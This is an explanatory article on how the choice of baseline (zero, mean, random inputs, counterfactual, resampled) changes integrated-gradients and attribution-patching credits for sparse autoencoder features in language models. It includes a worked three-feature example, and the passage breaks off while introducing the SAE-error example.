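# Choosing a baseline when attributing a model's output to sparse features

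## Sparse features, and why credit along a path needs a baseline

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) by passing vectors of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers. Researchers who study how a model reached a particular output want to measure how much each part of the activations contributed, but individual coordinates rarely correspond to anything a person can name. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide units that are easier to interpret. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. A feature is one such direction together with its activation, a non-negative number that measures how strongly the direction is present. Some features are easy to understand. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found one that activates on words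 related to nursing and another that activates on female-related words in biographies of women.

To measure how much a feature contributed, we compare the model's output with the feature at its original value to the output with the feature absent. When many features are removed at once, we also need a rule for dividing the difference among them. The baseline is the set of values that represents absence. It could be zero for every feature, each feature's average over some text, or the features' values on a different sentence. The choice of baseline can change which features get the credit.

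### How an SAE splits an activation

For an activation vector $x$, the decomposition is

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ (a unit vector), $f_i(x)$ is its activation, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the SAE error, the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Including the error makes the two sides exactly equal, so substituting the right-hand side into a running model does not change its output. This lets researchers treat features as working parts of the model. The error is not negligible, accounting for 1% to 15% of the variance in $x$ in the SAEs of Marks and colleagues. Those SAEs had 64 times as many features as $x$ has coordinates. In the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, only 54 to 108 features were active on average, depending on the layer.

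The encoder half of the SAE determines which features are active. It computes a pre-activation for each feature, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x$ plus a constant, and then applies a function that sets most of the results to zero. Suppose four features have pre-activations of −0.4, 0.2, 1.5 and 3.0. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves three features active. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest, so with $k = 1$ only the last feature stays active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. JumpReLU, which *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) brought to SAEs, gives each feature its own positive threshold $\theta$, leaves values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero. If every threshold is 0.5, the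 features at 1.5 and 3.0 stay active.

The type of encoder affects the credits. ReLU SAEs usually train with a penalty on the sum of the activations, and Gao and colleagues point out that this penalty shrinks every positive activation toward zero. The lost activation becomes part of the SAE error, along with any credit for it. A JumpReLU feature is either zero or above its threshold, so a gradual path from zero to its observed value passes through values that the encoder never produces.

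### From ablation to credit

The metric to be explained must be a single number. Marks and colleagues use the example of a model continuing "The teacher" or "The teachers", with the metric log P("are") − log P("is"). This equals the difference between the two words' logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. In *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) favour the logit difference over the log probability of one answer, because the latter can saturate and doesn't control for changes that boost the right and wrong answers alike.

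Ablation measures a feature's effect directly by replacing its activation to remove its information, running the rest of the model, and recording how much the metric changes. The replacement may be zero, a mean, or a value resampled from another input. In activation patching, it comes from a run on a deliberately chosen second input. Each feature needs its own run, which is slow when an SAE has tens of thousands of features.

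The effects of separate ablations can also fail to add up to the total effect. If a metric equals the product $f_1 f_2$ and both features are at 1, setting either one to zero takes the metric from 1 to 0, so each feature appears responsible for the whole change.

Integrated gradients deals with the double counting by moving all the features together. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced it for the inputs of a network, and the same formula works for SAE features. Start at the baseline values $f'$, move in a straight line to the observed values $f$, and at each point on the way record the slope of the metric $m$ with respect to each feature. Then

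$$\text{credit}_i = (f_i - f'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\big(f' + \alpha (f - f')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average slope along the path, with $\alpha$ running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the observed values. In the product example with a baseline of zero, both features equal $\alpha$ at each point on the path. The slope for each feature is the other's value, $\alpha$, which averages 1/2. Each feature therefore gets a credit of 1/2, and the two credits sum to the actual change of 1.

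The sum comes out right in general. By the chain rule, the rate at which the metric changes along the path is the sum, over features, of the slope times $(f_i - f'_i)$. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives the total change on one side and the credits on the other:

$$\sum_i \text{credit}_i = m(f) - m(f')$$

This property is called completeness. It needs only mild smoothness in the metric and holds for every baseline, so we can't use it to tell a good baseline from a bad one.

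If the SAE error stays at its observed value along the whole path, then $m(f')$ is the metric with the SAE features at baseline and the error unchanged. If the error also moves along the path, part of the credit goes to it. The sum of credits covers only one layer. A feature in layer 7 acts partly through features in layer 8, so adding credits across layers counts some influence twice.

### One gradient in place of the path

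Attribution patching takes a shortcut. It evaluates the slope once, at one end of the path, and multiplies by the same difference:

$$\text{credit}_i \approx (f_i - f'_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\Big|_{f}$$

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced the method as a fast approximation to activation patching. It uses two forward passes and one backward pass to produce estimates for every component at once. Nanda put the speed-up at about 30,000 times for every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The slope for an SAE feature is also easy to compute, because it is the dot product of the model's gradient at $x$ and the feature's direction $v_i$.

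The shortcut fails where the metric has flattened out. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $m(f) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - f)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $f$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the observed value is 2, the metric changes by 1, and the only feature should get all the credit. But the slope at 2 is zero, so the formula above gives the feature no credit. Nanda takes the gradient at the other end, on the run he patches into. Here that gives a slope of 1 times a difference of 2, which is twice the correct credit. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope along the path, 1/2, by the difference of 2 and gets the correct credit of 1.

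This can happen in many places in a language model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) traced false negatives in attribution patching to saturated attention and to effects that cancel. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case, in which the metric is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the patched model's output distribution lies from the original one. On the original input, the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so every component scores zero.

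Their remedy, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over blends of the two inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) still describe the same flat-gradient problem and remedy. EAP-IG blends the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), not the activations of the components it scores, so the completeness argument above does not apply to its scores.

Marks and colleagues compared both approximations of SAE feature effects, the single gradient and integrated gradients, with the exact effects on 30 inputs. The single gradient was mostly accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first layer's MLP (the feed-forward half of the layer) and in the early residual stream. Integrated gradients did significantly better there. These results come from one very small model, and the single gradient may be inaccurate in different places in a larger one.

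Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, work out the size of the error. Write $\delta$ for the change in a component's activation. The error of the one-gradient estimate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{a smaller remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. The estimate grows in proportion to $\delta$, while the leading error grows with its square. A baseline twice as far away in the same direction doubles the estimate and quadruples that error. So the baseline affects how well a single gradient can do the job, quite apart from which comparison it sets up.

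Zhang and Wang also found that most of the curvature comes from downstream layers. This downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature at the component and almost uncorrelated with it, so you can't tell whether a component's estimate is sound by inspecting that component alone. They left the extra curvature from SAE encoders to future work.

### Credit is always relative to something

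Slopes need no baseline, but they don't measure how much each input contributed to the output. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a toy model that predicts an investor's capital after ten years as $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The investor has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. Because the slopes are 1.05 and 10, the next dollar should go into the second investment. But the natural way to account for the final $115,000 is to attribute $105,000 to the first investment and $10,000 to the second.

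That answer is relative to investing nothing. Relative to an investor who would have put $95,000 into the first investment anyway, the contributions are $5,250 and $10,000. The ranking reverses even though the model is linear and every number is exact.

Credit depends even more on the baseline when features interact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the product example from above. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets a credit of 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature doesn't change along the path, so it gets no credit and the second gets all of it. Both sets of credits satisfy completeness, and each is correct for its own baseline.

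Sundararajan and colleagues based the need for a baseline on how people assign blame, by implicitly comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They wanted the model's score at the baseline to be near zero, so that the credits divide up the output itself. They also wanted the baseline to carry no signal, which a near-zero score does not guarantee. For example, a very slight change to a picture of a microscope can make an image classifier's score for "elephant" zero. With that picture as the baseline, the credits for a real elephant photo would partly describe the microscope picture. They chose a black picture as the baseline for images and an all-zero embedding for text, although no real text produces such an embedding.

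"No signal" is hard to define. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels et al., 2020) gives the example of a medical model with blood sugar among its inputs. Zero isn't a neutral value for that input, because a blood sugar of zero is fatal. If a patient really had that reading, a zero baseline would give it no credit, because it doesn't differ from the baseline. A black baseline likewise gives no credit to black pixels, even when the object in the picture is black.

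They tried several alternatives on an image classifier, and each one swapped one assumption for another:

- The most distant image within the valid pixel range avoids the blind spot, but it carries a lot of information about the original.
- A blurred copy favours fine detail, since smooth regions hardly change under blurring.
- Random noise, uniform or Gaussian, can land close to the observed pixel by chance, so it calls for averaging over many draws.
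- Real training images, also averaged over many draws, give a baseline from the data itself, at the price of slower convergence.

They then compared the baselines by removing the pixels with the highest attribution scores and measuring how far the classifier's score for the true class fell. The blurred baseline did especially well when they removed pixels by blurring them. Any test of this kind assumes a definition of a missing pixel, and they did not name a best baseline.

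### Carrying the method to SAE features

The 2017 criteria do not apply straightforwardly to features inside a language model. When the score is a difference in log probability, a value near zero means that the model gives the two answers nearly equal probability. Setting every feature to zero does not guarantee such a value, because the constant vector $b$ and possibly the SAE error remain and may still make one answer more likely.

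Marks and colleagues chose the baseline according to the data available. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, substituted the decomposition into the running model, and treated each feature and each SAE error at each token as a separate node. They estimated every node's effect on the metric with integrated gradients, using ten points per path, and kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold in absolute value. They scored the connections between nodes with a similar linear approximation. The resulting circuit is a subset of the model's features and errors that is supposed to produce the behaviour.

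The experiments on subject–verb agreement used pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. The baseline for each feature was its value on the partner sentence, the counterfactual input. A feature equally active on both sentences therefore gets no credit, however much the model relies on it, but a feature active only on the partner sentence can get credit. Other experiments, including one on a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a biography, had only single inputs and used a baseline of zero, so only active features could get credit.

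The zero-baseline scores determined which features were in the circuit for a classifier trained to predict profession. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier had learned to rely on gender. A person went through the features in the circuit and removed those that seemed to concern gender. On balanced data, accuracy at predicting profession then rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and accuracy at predicting gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The person judged only features in the circuit, so a different baseline might have led to different edits.

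Credit as defined above has the opposite sign from the indirect effect that Marks and colleagues report. Their indirect effect is the metric after patching minus the metric before, while credit is observed minus baseline, so a feature that raises the metric has positive credit and a negative indirect effect. Their agreement experiments reverse the metric so that helpful features have positive indirect effects. For "The parents", the metric is the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are", which rises when a patch makes the correct answer less likely. Their printed formula also sums the ten gradients without dividing by ten. This rescales every score without changing the ranking, but completeness requires the average. From here on, positive credit means that a feature raises the metric relative to the baseline.

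To evaluate the finished circuits, they used yet another replacement, setting everything outside the circuit to its mean over the dataset. They then measured how much of the metric remained, on a scale where the fully mean-ablated model scores zero and the intact model scores one. By this measure, called faithfulness, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, whereas neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. The agreement circuits were therefore selected using the partner sentence as the baseline but scored using the dataset mean.

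## One small model scored under five baselines

An invented example with three features is small enough to score by hand. Suppose the metric is

$$m = f_1 f_2 + 2 f_1 - 5 f_3$$

and the input we want to explain has features $(f_1, f_2, f_3) = (2, 3, 0)$. The metric is then 6 + 4 − 0 = 10. Feature $f_1$ raises the metric on its own, while $f_2$ raises it only in combination with $f_1$. Feature $f_3$ is an inhibitor, meaning that it lowers the metric when it is active. On this input it is inactive. There is no SAE error in the example.

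Some baselines depend on the features' values on other inputs. In the invented data, $f_1$ is 2 on half of the inputs, $f_2$ is 3 on a third, and $f_3$ is 4 on a quarter. Each feature is zero on the rest, so each has a mean of 1. $f_2$ is active only on inputs where $f_1$ is also active.

### Working out the credits

The metric is simple enough that we don't need to approximate the integral in the credit formula. The slope with respect to $f_1$ is $f_2 + 2$, and on a straight path $f_2$ averages the midpoint between its baseline and observed values. The slope with respect to $f_2$ is $f_1$, which averages its own midpoint. The slope with respect to $f_3$ is always −5. Writing baseline values with a prime, we get

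$$\text{credit}_1 = (f_1 - f_1')\left(\frac{f_1^{\,0}\,(f_2 + f_2')}{2} + 2\right), \qquad f_1^{\,0} = 1$$

The factor $f_1^{\,0}$ is what remains of $f_1$ after differentiating $f_1 f_2$. It equals 1 and drops out, so the three credits are

$$\text{credit}_1 = (f_1 - f_1')\left(\frac{f_2 + f_2'}{2} + 2\right)$$

$$\text{credit}_2 = (f_2 - f_2')\,\frac{f_1 + f_1'}{2}$$

$$\text{credit}_3 = -5\,(f_3 - f_3')$$

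*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the same split for a product of two variables. The paper uses it, for example, to divide a change in an advertiser's spending between the number of clicks and the price per click.

From a baseline of zero, $f_1$ moves by 2 with an average slope of 3.5, which gives it a credit of 7. $f_2$ moves by 3 with an average slope of 1, so its credit is 3. $f_3$ doesn't move, so its credit is 0. The metric is 0 at the baseline, and the credits sum to 10.

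At the mean baseline, (1, 1, 1), the metric is 1 + 2 − 5 = −2. $f_1$ moves by 1 with an average slope of 4, so its credit is 4. $f_2$ moves by 2 with an average slope of 1.5, so its credit is 3. $f_3$ falls from 1 to 0 with a slope of −5, so its credit is +5. The credits total 12.

For a baseline of random inputs, we compute the credits against each input in the data and average them. (Expected gradients estimates this kind of average by sampling.) The inputs fall into three groups:

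- On half of them, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both zero, and the two credits are 7 and 3.
- On a sixth, $f_1$ is 2 and $f_2$ is zero. The credits are 0 and 6.
- On the remaining third, both features have their observed values and get no credit.

$f_1$ averages 7/2 = 3.5, and $f_2$ averages 3/2 + 6/6 = 2.5. $f_3$ gets a credit of 20 against the quarter of inputs where it is 4 and 0 against the others, so it averages 5, which brings the total to 11.

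For the counterfactual baseline, suppose the matched input has $f_1$ but lacks $f_2$, so its features are (2, 0, 0) and its metric is 4. Only $f_2$ changes along the path. It changes by 3 with a slope of 2, so it gets all 6 units of credit.

The last baseline resamples only the active features. It leaves zeros unchanged and replaces each positive value with one sampled from the same feature's positive values. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) used this rule to ablate single features. In the invented data, the only positive value is 2 for $f_1$ and 3 for $f_2$, so the baseline equals the observed input and every credit is zero.

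| Baseline | Metric at baseline | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Mean | −2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Random inputs, averaged | −1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 11 |
| Counterfactual | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Active features resampled | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why the ranking changes

$f_1$ ranks first under the zero baseline, $f_3$ under the mean and $f_2$ under the counterfactual. Approximation error doesn't explain these differences, because every number in the table is exact.

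The credit for $f_3$ may look strange, because the feature is inactive on the input we are explaining. But it follows directly from the formula. When a feature's observed value is zero, its credit reduces to

$$\text{credit}_i = -f_i' \times \text{average slope}$$

A feature that is inactive on the input can get nonzero credit only if it is active in the baseline. An inhibitor has a negative slope, so its absence then gets positive credit. This is reasonable if we are comparing the input with typical inputs, since the metric is high here partly because something that often lowers it is missing. A zero baseline always gives an absent inhibitor zero credit, however strong the inhibitor is.

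*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) reports a similar result for a real model, which gave one person a low probability of earning more than $50,000 a year. The paper explains this prediction with Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could switch from baseline to observed values. With reference values drawn uniformly from the whole input space, capital gain received a credit of −0.79, and no other feature exceeded 0.04 in size. Yet this person, like over 90% of the people in the dataset, had no capital gain. Uniform sampling almost never produces an exact zero, so nearly every reference had a capital gain. With references drawn from the actual data, the credit shrank to −0.03.

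So the credit for an inactive feature depends on how often the feature is active in the reference data. If $f_3$ were 4 on a tenth of inputs instead of a quarter, its mean would be 0.4 and its credit would fall from 5 to 2. $f_1$ would then rank first under both the mean and the random-input baselines, even though the model and the explained input would be the same.

The counterfactual baseline gives $f_1$ no credit because $f_1$ stays fixed at 2 along the path, even though setting it to zero would reduce the metric from 10 to 0. All 6 units from the product $f_1 f_2$ go to $f_2$, whereas a zero baseline splits them equally between the two features.

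Sometimes we want to hold features fixed in this way. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example of a rejected loan applicant, who can finish high school but can't get younger. A useful explanation might use a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change.

The zeros in the last row arise partly because each feature has only one active value. Suppose instead that $f_2$, when active, is equally often 1 and 5. Its overall mean is still 1. With $f_1$ fixed at 2, resampling $f_2$ gives it a credit of 4 against a baseline of 1 and −4 against a baseline of 5. The average is still zero, but now because two sizeable effects cancel. Merrick and Taly found the same kind of cancellation in a model of bicycle rentals, where the hour of the day had a tiny average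 credit but the largest credit in absolute value against more than 60% of the individual references. They recommend checking the spread of the credits before relying on their mean.

### What the totals compare

Completeness holds in every row of the table, but the credits add up to a different quantity in each. With the zero baseline, they add up to the whole metric, because the metric happens to be zero there. With random inputs as the baseline, they add up to the difference between 10 and −1, the average metric in the data. With the counterfactual baseline, they add up to only 6, the difference in the metric between the two inputs.

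The mean baseline's total of 12 is the gap between 10 and −2, which is the metric *at the average features*, not the average metric. No input in the data has the average features (1, 1, 1), since $f_1$ is always 0 or 2.

Merrick and Taly argue that we should choose references to fit the question, and illustrate this with a rejected loan application for which the model predicted a default risk of 0.28. Compared with all applications, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. Compared with accepted applications only, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11. If the question is why this application failed where others succeeded, accepted applications are the relevant baseline, and using all applications would wrongly suggest that income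 played no part.

### When the mean matches the average over inputs

The mean and random-input baselines both use the whole dataset, and they give the same credits if the metric is linear. Each credit is then a fixed slope times $(f_i - f_i')$, so averaging the credit over many values of $f_i'$ gives the same result as using their mean. Sundararajan and Najmi state the equality for linear functions of independent features, in a comparison that also includes a third method. For the two baselines here, linearity is enough, and the features don't need to be independent.

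Our metric isn't linear, because it contains the product $f_1 f_2$. The average of that product over the data is 6 × 1/3 = 2, but the product of the two means is 1. The difference is the covariance of the two features, which is positive because $f_2$ is active only where $f_1$ is. The average metric is therefore −1, compared with −2 at the mean activations, and the total credit falls from 12 to 11. The two features split this reduction equally, so $f_1$ drops from 4 to 3.5 and $f_2$ from 3 to 2.5. The credit for $f_3$ stays at 5 because $f_3$ enters the metric linearly.

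The credits also depend on whether we sample whole inputs or each feature separately. Sundararajan and Najmi use two features that are either both 0 or both 1, equally often, and take their product as the metric. The metric averages 0.5 over real inputs but 0.25 if we draw the features independently. In our example, independent draws would remove the covariance and give exactly the mean baseline's credits, (4, 3, 5). They would also produce baselines with $f_2$ active and $f_1$ inactive, which never happens in the data.

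Independent draws and the mean agree here because the metric is linear in each feature separately. If the metric contained $f_1^2$, the two would differ even with no covariance, because the average of $f_1^2$ is 2 and the square of the mean of $f_1$ is 1.

### Moving all the features or only one

All of the credits above come from moving the features together along one path. If we instead move only one feature and hold the others at their observed values, integrating the slope along that path gives the exact effect of ablating the feature. With a zero baseline, the effects are 10 for $f_1$, 6 for $f_2$ and 0 for $f_3$.

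These sum to 16, although the metric is only 10, because the 6 units from the product count twice.

| Baseline | Moved together | Sum | Moved alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7, 3, 0 | 10 | 10, 6, 0 | 16 |
| Mean | 4, 3, 5 | 12 | 5, 4, 5 | 14 |
| Random inputs, averaged | 3.5, 2.5, 5 | 11 | 5, 4, 5 | 14 |
| Counterfactual | 0, 6, 0 | 6 | 0, 6, 0 | 6 |
| Active features resampled | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

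The two methods agree for the counterfactual because only one feature differs there. The mean and random-input baselines have identical single-feature effects because our metric is linear in any one feature when the others are fixed, so the covariance has no effect. Ablating one feature at a time would therefore show no difference between mean ablation and resampling in this model, even though the joint credits differ.

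The double counting can be large. Sun and Sundararajan consider a firm whose spending on a foreign good is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Resetting only the amount to its old value would save 18, resetting only the price would save 82.5, and resetting only the exchange rate would save 30, for a total of 130.5. The joint path credits them with about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1 respectively, which sum to 86.

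We can also get the joint credits in our example by switching features on one at a time and averaging over the possible orders. Starting from zero, switching on $f_1$ adds 4 and then switching on $f_2$ adds 6. In the opposite order, $f_2$ adds nothing and then $f_1$ adds 10. The averages are again 7 for $f_1$ and 3 for $f_2$. Sun and Sundararajan proved that this always works for multilinear functions, which are sums of products where no variable appears twice in the same product. The result still holds if we add terms that each depend on one variable.

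Language models are not multilinear, so the agreement is not guaranteed. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two values, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first value, because it is smaller along the whole path. Averaging over orders gives each value 1/2. Ablating either value alone takes the function from 1 to 0, so each single-feature effect is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between integrated gradients and averaging over orders somewhat subjective.

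Which method to use depends on what we plan to do with the numbers. To predict the effect of deleting $f_1$ alone, we use its single-feature effect of 10, not its joint credit of 7. To divide up the whole metric without double counting, we need the joint credits. Neither set directly predicts the effect of deleting an arbitrary group of features, because that effect depends on interactions within the group and with the remaining features.

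Marks and colleagues define a feature's effect as the result of patching that feature alone. Their integrated-gradients estimates can run in parallel for features that do not depend on one another. If a parallel run moves all of those features at once, it produces joint credits instead, which can differ from the single-feature effects as much as 7 differs from 10.

### The question behind each baseline

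- **Zero:** How much does each active feature add to the metric, compared with a state in which no feature is active?
- **Mean:** How much does the metric change because each feature differs from its average activation?
- **Random inputs:** How much does each feature contribute, on average, to the difference in the metric between this input and one drawn from the data?
- **Counterfactual:** How much does each feature contribute to the difference in the metric between this input and its matched partner?
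- **Active features resampled:** Given which features are active, how much does it matter that they have these particular strengths and not others they take when active?

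## Zero as the baseline

Zero is often an arbitrary value for part of a neural network. If a neuron's activation ranges from 1 to 3, setting it to zero puts the network in a state that doesn't otherwise occur. An SAE feature, by contrast, is already zero on most inputs.

Hanna and Mueller (2024) defend the zero baseline in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. They studied how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, a larger open model from Google, read ambiguous fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill", which could continue with a comma if the politician signed the bill, or with "was" if "the bill" begins a new clause. They scored features by integrated gradients from zero, with ten steps per path. They argue that zeroing sparse features is principled, unlike zeroing neurons, because a feature is nonzero only when it makes part of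 the activation differ from its mean. Setting the feature to zero should then return that part to its mean.

Marks and colleagues made the same distinction in their profession experiment. In one comparison, they removed the 55 units that did most to reveal gender, setting features to zero and neurons to their means. Profession accuracy was 88.5% after removing features and 75.5% after removing neurons, but the two conditions differed in both the kind of unit and the replacement value. Using zero without a principled reason doesn't always change the result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* zeroed attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons, and reached the same conclusions when it repeated the experiments with mean ablation.

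### What the model receives when every feature is zero

When every feature is zero, the SAE outputs only its bias, the constant vector $b$, so the rest of the model receives $b$ (plus the SAE error, if we keep it) rather than a vector of zeros. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes $b$ as a centering term. In the standard design, the encoder also subtracts $b$ from the activation before computing the features, so the features represent departures from $b$.

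Hanna and Mueller's argument therefore needs $b$ to be close to the mean activation. Suppose training minimises the average squared reconstruction error. At the best $b$, the error must average zero, because otherwise we could add the average error to $b$ and do better. Writing averages with a bar, this gives

$$b = \bar{x} - \sum_i \bar{f}_i\, v_i$$

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) also relies on the fact that an unconstrained bias can absorb any reconstruction error along the mean. The best bias is the mean activation minus the features' average contribution. Because feature activations are never negative, that contribution is zero only if the features' directions happen to cancel out.

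Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 10 on nine tenths of inputs and 14 on the rest. An SAE can reproduce it exactly with $b = 10$ and a single feature whose activation is 4 on that remaining tenth. Setting all features to zero then gives 10, which is close to the mean of 10.4. But if the coordinate is 14 on nine tenths of inputs and the feature is active on all of those, $b$ is still 10 while the mean is 13.6. Sparsity training discourages this, because the SAE could instead set $b$ to 14 and use a feature pointing the other way that is active only on the remaining tenth.

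Many SAEs also start training with $b$ near the middle of the data. Gao and colleagues initialise it at the geometric median of a sample of activations, the point with the smallest total distance to the sampled points. *Breaking the Block* (2025), which trains SAEs for instruction-tuned models, does the same. Delisle and Tan subtract the mean before the encoder and add it back after the decoder, with all biases starting at zero. Their all-zero state therefore begins exactly at the mean, although training can move it.

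The practice isn't universal. According to Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Anthropic initialised the bias at the mean in its 2023 work but left the step out of later releases. Simon and colleagues tested how well training makes up for this, using synthetic activations. The answer depended on the size of the mean relative to the variation between tokens:

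| Size of mean relative to variation | How much of the mean the bias learned |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 times | About 99%, within about 200,000 steps |
| About 20 times | About 90%, after 2 million steps |
| 30 times or more | 50–70% |

The features learn a large mean faster than the bias does, because the effect of a small change in a feature's weights grows with the size of the input. Once the features reproduce the mean, little error remains to change the bias.

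For language models this is probably a modest problem. The ratio is below 1 in GPT-2 and about 15 in AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. But the ratio varies by layer, and it is easy to check a given SAE by computing the mean activation over some text and seeing whether $b$ lies much closer to that mean than a typical activation does.

### Why only active features need credit

A zero baseline gives inactive features no credit, so their attributions don't need to be calculated. In the densest of Marks and colleagues' SAEs, about 215 of 32,768 features are active on an average token, so more than 99% of the features can be skipped. A mean baseline loses this advantage because every feature that is ever active has a positive mean.

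The path is simple too. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from baseline to observed values, the SAE's output is

$$b + \alpha \sum_i f_i v_i$$

From a baseline of zero, every active feature grows in proportion and no other feature appears. Someone interpreting the result by hand then has a short list of features to examine, all active on the input. After dropping features with small effects, Hanna and Mueller had 65 to annotate for one kind of ambiguous sentence in Pythia-70M and 155 for another.

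### Features that are active on most inputs

The argument for zero is weakest for features that are nearly always active. Suppose a feature's activation is never zero, averages 10, and is 11 on the input we are explaining, and each unit of activation adds 2 to the output. With a baseline of zero, the feature gets a credit of 22. It would get 20 on an average input, so only 2 of the 22 units are specific to this input.

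A credit of 22 can still be correct. If a model tends to favor "is" over "are" whatever the sentence, an always-active feature may well be the cause, and attribution with a zero baseline will credit it. But the high score doesn't explain why the model favored "is" more strongly in this sentence than in others.

Such features do occur. Simon and colleagues found that when the mean activation is large compared with the variation between tokens, most features are either always on or never on. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work that found densely active features in Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

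Delisle and Tan study a related problem. On some tokens, a few coordinates of the activation take enormous values, which the model uses to draw attention to those tokens. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, when an SAE allows 64 active features, about 63 of those active on such tokens are at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction. Setting everything to zero on these tokens removes the enormous values along with the token's content, so the credits partly measure how much the model depends on those values to direct attention.

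The remedy is to subtract each activation's component along the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back after decoding. This also changes the zero baseline. With every feature at zero, the model receives the mean, the learned bias and the token's own component along that direction. The baseline therefore includes the enormous values, and the features no longer get credit for them.

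### When a missing feature matters

In the three-feature example, the mean baseline gave the inhibitor $f_3$ a credit of 5, and the zero baseline gave it 0. A realistic version comes from Hanna and Mueller, who report that the models predict "was" if a comma follows the verb, as in "After the politician signed, the bill". A model therefore predicts a comma at the end of the original fragment partly because there is none after "signed". Any feature that detects the earlier comma is inactive on the original fragment, so a zero baseline gives it no credit.

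A feature that is inactive on an input adds nothing to the activation, so zero is a good baseline for finding which active features produced an output, but a poor one for explaining why that output differs from the model's usual output.

### Is the bias part of what we remove?

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post defending integrated gradients, raises a difficulty with using zero as the baseline. Researchers often fold a layer's biases into its activations by adding an activation that always equals 1 and using the biases as its weights. This doesn't change the calculation, but "set every activation to zero" could then mean either setting the constant 1 to zero as well or leaving it at 1.

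The same ambiguity applies to SAEs. We could describe $b$ as the contribution of one extra feature that is always at 1. If we zero that feature too, the SAE outputs the zero vector. In the one-coordinate example above, this would put the coordinate at 0, although it is always 10 or 14 in the data. Hanna and Mueller's defence works only if we keep $b$. Keeping it is reasonable, since $b$ doesn't depend on the input, but we have to state this choice because the attributions depend on it.

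Apollo Research also point out an inconsistency between layers. They want the credits for a downstream activation to add up to that activation. But a sigmoid function, for example, outputs 1/2 when its input is 0, so the credits from a zero baseline add up to the output minus 1/2. With SAEs, setting every feature in layer 7 to zero still sends an activation to layer 8, and the SAE there will usually encode it with some active features. Having all features at zero in layer 7 is therefore a different state of the model from having all features at zero in layer 8. The mean has a similar problem, and Apollo Research say they don't yet have a principled way to choose a baseline.

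### What to do with the SAE error

The reconstruction is imperfect, so the zero baseline isn't fully specified until we decide what happens to the SAE error. A small example shows how much depends on this. Let the metric be

$$m = 3f + fe + 4e$$

where $f$ is a feature at 2 and $e$ is the size of the error, at 1. The metric is 6 + 2 + 4 = 12.

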